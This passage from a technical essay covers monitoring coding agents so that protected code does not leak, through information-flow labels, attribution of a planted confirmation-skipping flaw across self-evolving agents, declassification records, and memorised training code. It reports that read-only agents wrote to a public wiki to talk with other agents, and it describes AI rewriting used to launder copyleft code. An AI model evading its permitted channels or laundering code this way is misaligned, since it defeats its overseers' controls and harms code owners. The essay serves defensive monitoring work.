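The simplest remedy is to close the channel, as Flowsh and Tether can, but many projects' tests need a running server or database. The alternative is to treat the whole database as one object and label it with the join of everything the agent has put in. Once a single row contains protected code, every later query result carries the label. Sistla and colleagues suggest translating queries into actions on the data they touch, which would allow finer labels, but they haven't built this. Until then, a project could give each session its own temporary database, so that the label disappears with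 the database.

This gap is an engineering problem because the data passes through a point that the project controls. The exception is software outside the sandbox, such as the developer's editor, which Flowsh trusts.

### New sessions and other agents

Labels have to outlast the session that created them. In one test scenario in *Ghost in the Agent*, an agent saved a confidential forecast to its memory, and the figure appeared in a report three days later. Fides couldn't connect the report to the saved forecast.

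Storing the label with the data closes this gap and keeps the agent's memory usable. In Girrens and Wang's tests, when the agent needed an earlier result that was available, it retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% of the time with them.

Flowsh keeps its labels in extended attributes, which Git doesn't save, so a fresh clone of the repository has no labels. A project could keep a separate list of file hashes and their labels, and use it to restore the labels after each clone. A file edited elsewhere would no longer match its hash in the list and would need a new check.

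Agents that work together should send their context label with every message. This works only if the same system manages all of them and they have no other way to communicate. Kim and colleagues mention that OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents. Code passed this way comes back without a label. Flowsh therefore treats every web request, even one that only asks for a page, as a possible way for data to leave.

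### Tracing a transfer that nobody recorded

If agents have copied code from each other without a record, their saved versions may still show where it came from. Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested this with agents that repeatedly revise their own programs and adopt functions from one another. The programs route requests to tools, and one version was given a flaw that allowed a certain kind of request to skip the usual confirmation. The researchers then let the flaw spread.

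The task is to start from one agent with the flaw and name the agent and version that introduced it, or to conclude that the flaw arose locally. The method has every agent's saved code with timestamps, but no record of who copied from whom. It works as follows:

1. It goes back to the first version of the audited program that has the flaw, so that later edits don't confuse the comparison.
2. It finds the three other agents whose versions of the affected function look most similar. From each, it takes the most similar version and the first version with the flaw, if there is one.
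3. It puts each of these functions into the audited program and runs the result on 23 fixed inputs, plus a test for the flaw. A function remains a candidate only if the program responds as it did before.
4. It selects the earliest remaining candidate and repeats the search from that agent, until it finds no earlier source.

The method needs two versions of the code from each agent to trace copying that passes through another agent. Suppose agent B copies a flawed function from A, changes some of its ordinary behaviour and passes it to C. B's later version matches C's and its first flawed version matches A's, so the two together link C back to A.

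The full method gave exactly the right answer in 96.8% of 158 cases. Comparing the text of whole programs was right in 20.9%. Testing the behaviour of every saved version without repeating the search was right in 77.2%, and often stopped at an intermediary. The full method also solved all 34 cases in a new set, and 9 of 11 with other kinds of flaw. It took an average of 0.57 seconds per case.

These were small, controlled histories with three to seven agents. The method also depends on having the source's files. When Yu and Cui removed the true source's history from 135 cases, the method returned "no outside source" in 7 and identified a different agent as the source in 128. A confident answer is therefore unreliable if the archive may be missing the true source.

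Copied pricing code would also be harder to trace than a planted flaw. Two correct implementations of the same discount rules should give the same output for every valid input, whether or not one derives from the other. The method would help mainly when both share something the task doesn't require, such as the same bug or an unusual way of rounding. Even then, a match is only a lead to investigate. In both failures with other kinds of flaw, a middleman's revised code matched the code of an unrelated agent that had made the same mistake earlier.

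### One host, many sources

Flowsh gives every response from a website the same label. If github.com counts as free, the agent can fetch a public copy of core/pricing.py without raising its label. If the site counts as protected, everything the agent writes after reading an unrelated library's documentation there is labeled protected too.

A project can instead label each repository or page address. Kim and colleagues suggest several refinements, including labels based on the response's content or on which data the agent's login can reach. A trusted site could also supply its own labels. All of these need a proxy that can read encrypted traffic. Tether currently decrypts traffic only for simulated sites, and Flowsh's proxy doesn't support protocols that run over UDP, including the newest version of HTTP.

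Exact addresses are still not enough, because one page of search results can mix code from many repositories, and a copy may exist at an address nobody has listed. Searching each response for the module's fingerprints detects the code in both cases, unless it has been rewritten.

### Choices that leave no text behind

A log can't establish whether implicit flow occurred, as a two-line program from Denning and Denning shows. The program sets *y* to 1, then changes it to 0 only if *x* is 0. When *x* is 1, the log contains only `y := 1`, which doesn't show that *y* depends on *x*. Detecting the dependence requires comparing the run with what would have happened if *x* had been 0. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that for this reason no monitor of a single run can precisely control implicit flow.

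The safe rule is to label everything the agent writes after it reads protected code, but in the running example this labels 11 files with no copied code to catch one copy. The alternative is to follow only visible content and accept some missed copies. *GIF* (2026) labels individual tokens and estimates which of them influenced the output. A second model then uses this evidence to decide whether to allow the action. This could reduce both false alarms and missed copies, but *GIF* uses its influence scores only as rankings because they aren't comparable between methods, and someone still has to set the threshold for too much influence.

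Two methods avoid this choice by limiting what the model sees. One is to generate the file again without showing the model the protected text. The other is to show it only fixed-form answers about the module, but several answers together can reveal more than any one of them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so *n* answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten answers are far too few to convey a function body but enough to identify one discount threshold among 1,024. A gate that leaves such answers unlabelled should therefore count them.

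For a ban on copying, accepting misses is usually better, because the owners want the module to influence the files that call it. A miss would matter if the agent had adopted an arbitrary sequence of calculations from the module without repeating any code. A rule meant to cover such cases should cover them explicitly, because a tracker can't determine from the word "copy" how much of a design is protected.

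### Specifications: laundering or clean room

When an agent passes a description of core/pricing.py to another agent, the original wording is lost, but code written from the description is still derived from the file, so the description has to carry the file's label. Launder-Bench found that similarity tools seldom give usable evidence against such rewrites, so without the label there is little evidence of where the code came from.

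But a clean room works the same way. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes AI rewriting both as a way to launder copyleft code and as something a user could plausibly defend in court as a clean room. The two cases may produce identical files. They differ in whether someone with authority approved the description, what it contained, and whether the second agent was kept away from the original. A coding agent doesn't provide that separation by default. Moumoula and colleagues point out that the loop that writes the new code can also read the old code whenever it has access.

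However, authorisation doesn't make every rewrite a clean-room rewrite. The owners of core/pricing.py can permit any copy they like, so their approval satisfies the project's own rule. But if the original belongs to another company, the person who approves the description usually works for the company that wants the rewrite. That approval carries little weight unless the record also shows what the description contained and what the second agent could read.

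The gate can't decide this from lineage, because the lineage is the same either way. It needs an explicit declassification rule, and existing systems offer several parts of one:

- *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with text that an attacker may have written, lets a model propose a value but keeps it labelled until trusted code has checked it. The code can release only narrow items, such as a file path or one option from a fixed list. Long explanations in prose keep their label.
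- *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one use, one recipient, an exact text and particular versions of its sources. A model's judgement about meaning can stop a release or refer it to someone else, but can't approve it.
- *APPA* logs each exception and applies it to one exact call. The exception leaves all labels unchanged and gives no permission for later calls.

Function names and signatures are narrow enough for trusted code to release automatically, but a specification in English is not. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* has a separate model compare the proposed output with the protected records and release it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. That makes sense for private data, but any useful specification of the pricing module will be related to it, so a person who knows the module has to decide whether to release the specification.

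### What a release should state

Suppose the owners want a separate implementation for a quotes service that can't import core/. An agent that has read the module drafts the specification, and the maintainer approves this release:

```
RELEASE      specs/quote_pricing.md, hash 41d8

Source       core/pricing.py, version 9c1e
Drafted by   Session 112, which read the module
Content      Behaviour that the project's tests check;
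             no code, private names or internal steps
Approved by  Maintainer of core/pricing.py
Reader       One new session that cannot open the module
Destination  services/quotes/pricing.py
Expires      When that session ends
Afterwards   Compare the new file with the module and mark it
             "from approved specification 41d8"
```

The hash prevents the agent from adding details after approval. The limits on reader and destination stop another session from using the specification to put a third version in utils/. The final mark replaces the pricing label, so the new file no longer triggers the gate, but an auditor can still see where it came from. Removing that history would make the file falsely appear unrelated to core/pricing.py.

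The line about content is the hardest to enforce, but benchmark designers have a practical way to keep internal details out of a specification. For *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), engineers and a model wrote specifications for 186 software projects. Every behaviour in a specification had to have a test, and the agent chose the internal structure, private helper functions and file layout. Claude Opus 5, the most successful of 13 models, built a project that passed every hidden test in 67.7% of its attempts. An agent can therefore often build working software without being given internal details, and a reviewer can delete any sentence that isn't needed to pass a test.

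The release may be avoidable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had a model write specifications from the developers' tests, commit messages and issue reports instead of from their code. Two models, starting from the project as it was before each change, together solved 78% of these specifications. If the tests for core/pricing.py are free to read, a specification written only from them needs no declassification. The owners should first check that the tests don't use a copy of the algorithm to calculate the expected prices.

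### Code recalled from training

A model can also write protected code that it saw only in training, in which case the session contains a write but no read. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls a passage discoverably memorised if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that came before it. Only a label on the model itself could cover code written from training, and every file in every session would inherit that label.

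Closing off the workspace doesn't help either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding benchmark, acknowledges that its precautions stop agents from looking up solutions during a test but can't remove what the models learned in training.

Recent measurements show that recall of public code is common enough to matter. Most of them use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from well-known Python projects:

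- *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites tests by OpenAI in which every leading model could reproduce the official fix or verbatim details of the problem for some tasks. It also cites a 2025 study in which models reproduced these fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.
- *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models a task's identifier and a few facts about the problem, but no access to the project. Each model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks. Some of this could be good guesswork, since the facts also help a capable model work out the fix.
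- *SWE Atlas* (2026) found the opposite on its own tasks. It compared successful solutions with the official ones and concluded from the similarity scores that the agents had written them independently.

These rates come from famous projects that appear in many places online, so they probably overstate the risk for an obscure module. The conclusion in *SWE Atlas* is also stronger than its evidence, because a model can remember how code works and write it differently.

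Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured that kind of recall. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models and selected those with distinctive logic, such as fixed business rules. Each model saw a function's signature and some of the code before it, and had to write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted the function as memorised if three things were true:

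- The two versions behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their text was not closely similar.
- A reference model with little or no exposure to that data, usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model, failed to produce an equivalent function.

Depending on the model and the data, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. Another 0.3% to 1.0% were near-verbatim copies that the reference model did not produce. In one example, the text similarity was only 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the new function behaved like the original on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's function did so on none. The larger OLMo-3 model memorised 20% to 70% more functions in this way than the smaller one.

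A project that uses a closed model doesn't have the reference model needed to tell whether the coding model remembered code or was skilled enough to write it itself. An older model from the same company is a poor substitute because the newer one may simply be better at programming. Meeus and colleagues found that a language model could judge whether two functions were equivalent, catching 68% of the matches with a 1% false-alarm rate. That would help find recalled code, but it wouldn't show that the coding model had recalled it.

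Recall also undermines the perplexity test, one of the influence tests. This test removes a file's label if the text is nearly as predictable to the model without core/pricing.py in its context. If the model has memorised the module, a verbatim copy will be predictable even without that context, so the test could remove the copy's label. The gate should compare a file with the module before it lets this test remove the label.

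The trajectory can still help by recording the model's version. If the model's training data ended before anyone wrote core/pricing.py, it can't have memorised the module, though it may know older code that the module was based on. The same is true of a private module that has never been in a training set. Privacy is becoming a weaker guarantee, however, because companies increasingly train models on their users' coding sessions, as Meeus and colleagues note. Code that an agent reads at step 5 could then enter a later model's training data and reappear in someone else's project, with no log connecting the two. The owners can reduce that risk by choosing a provider that agrees not to train on their sessions. For code that is already public, they have to compare every new file with the protected modules, whether or not the file carries a label.
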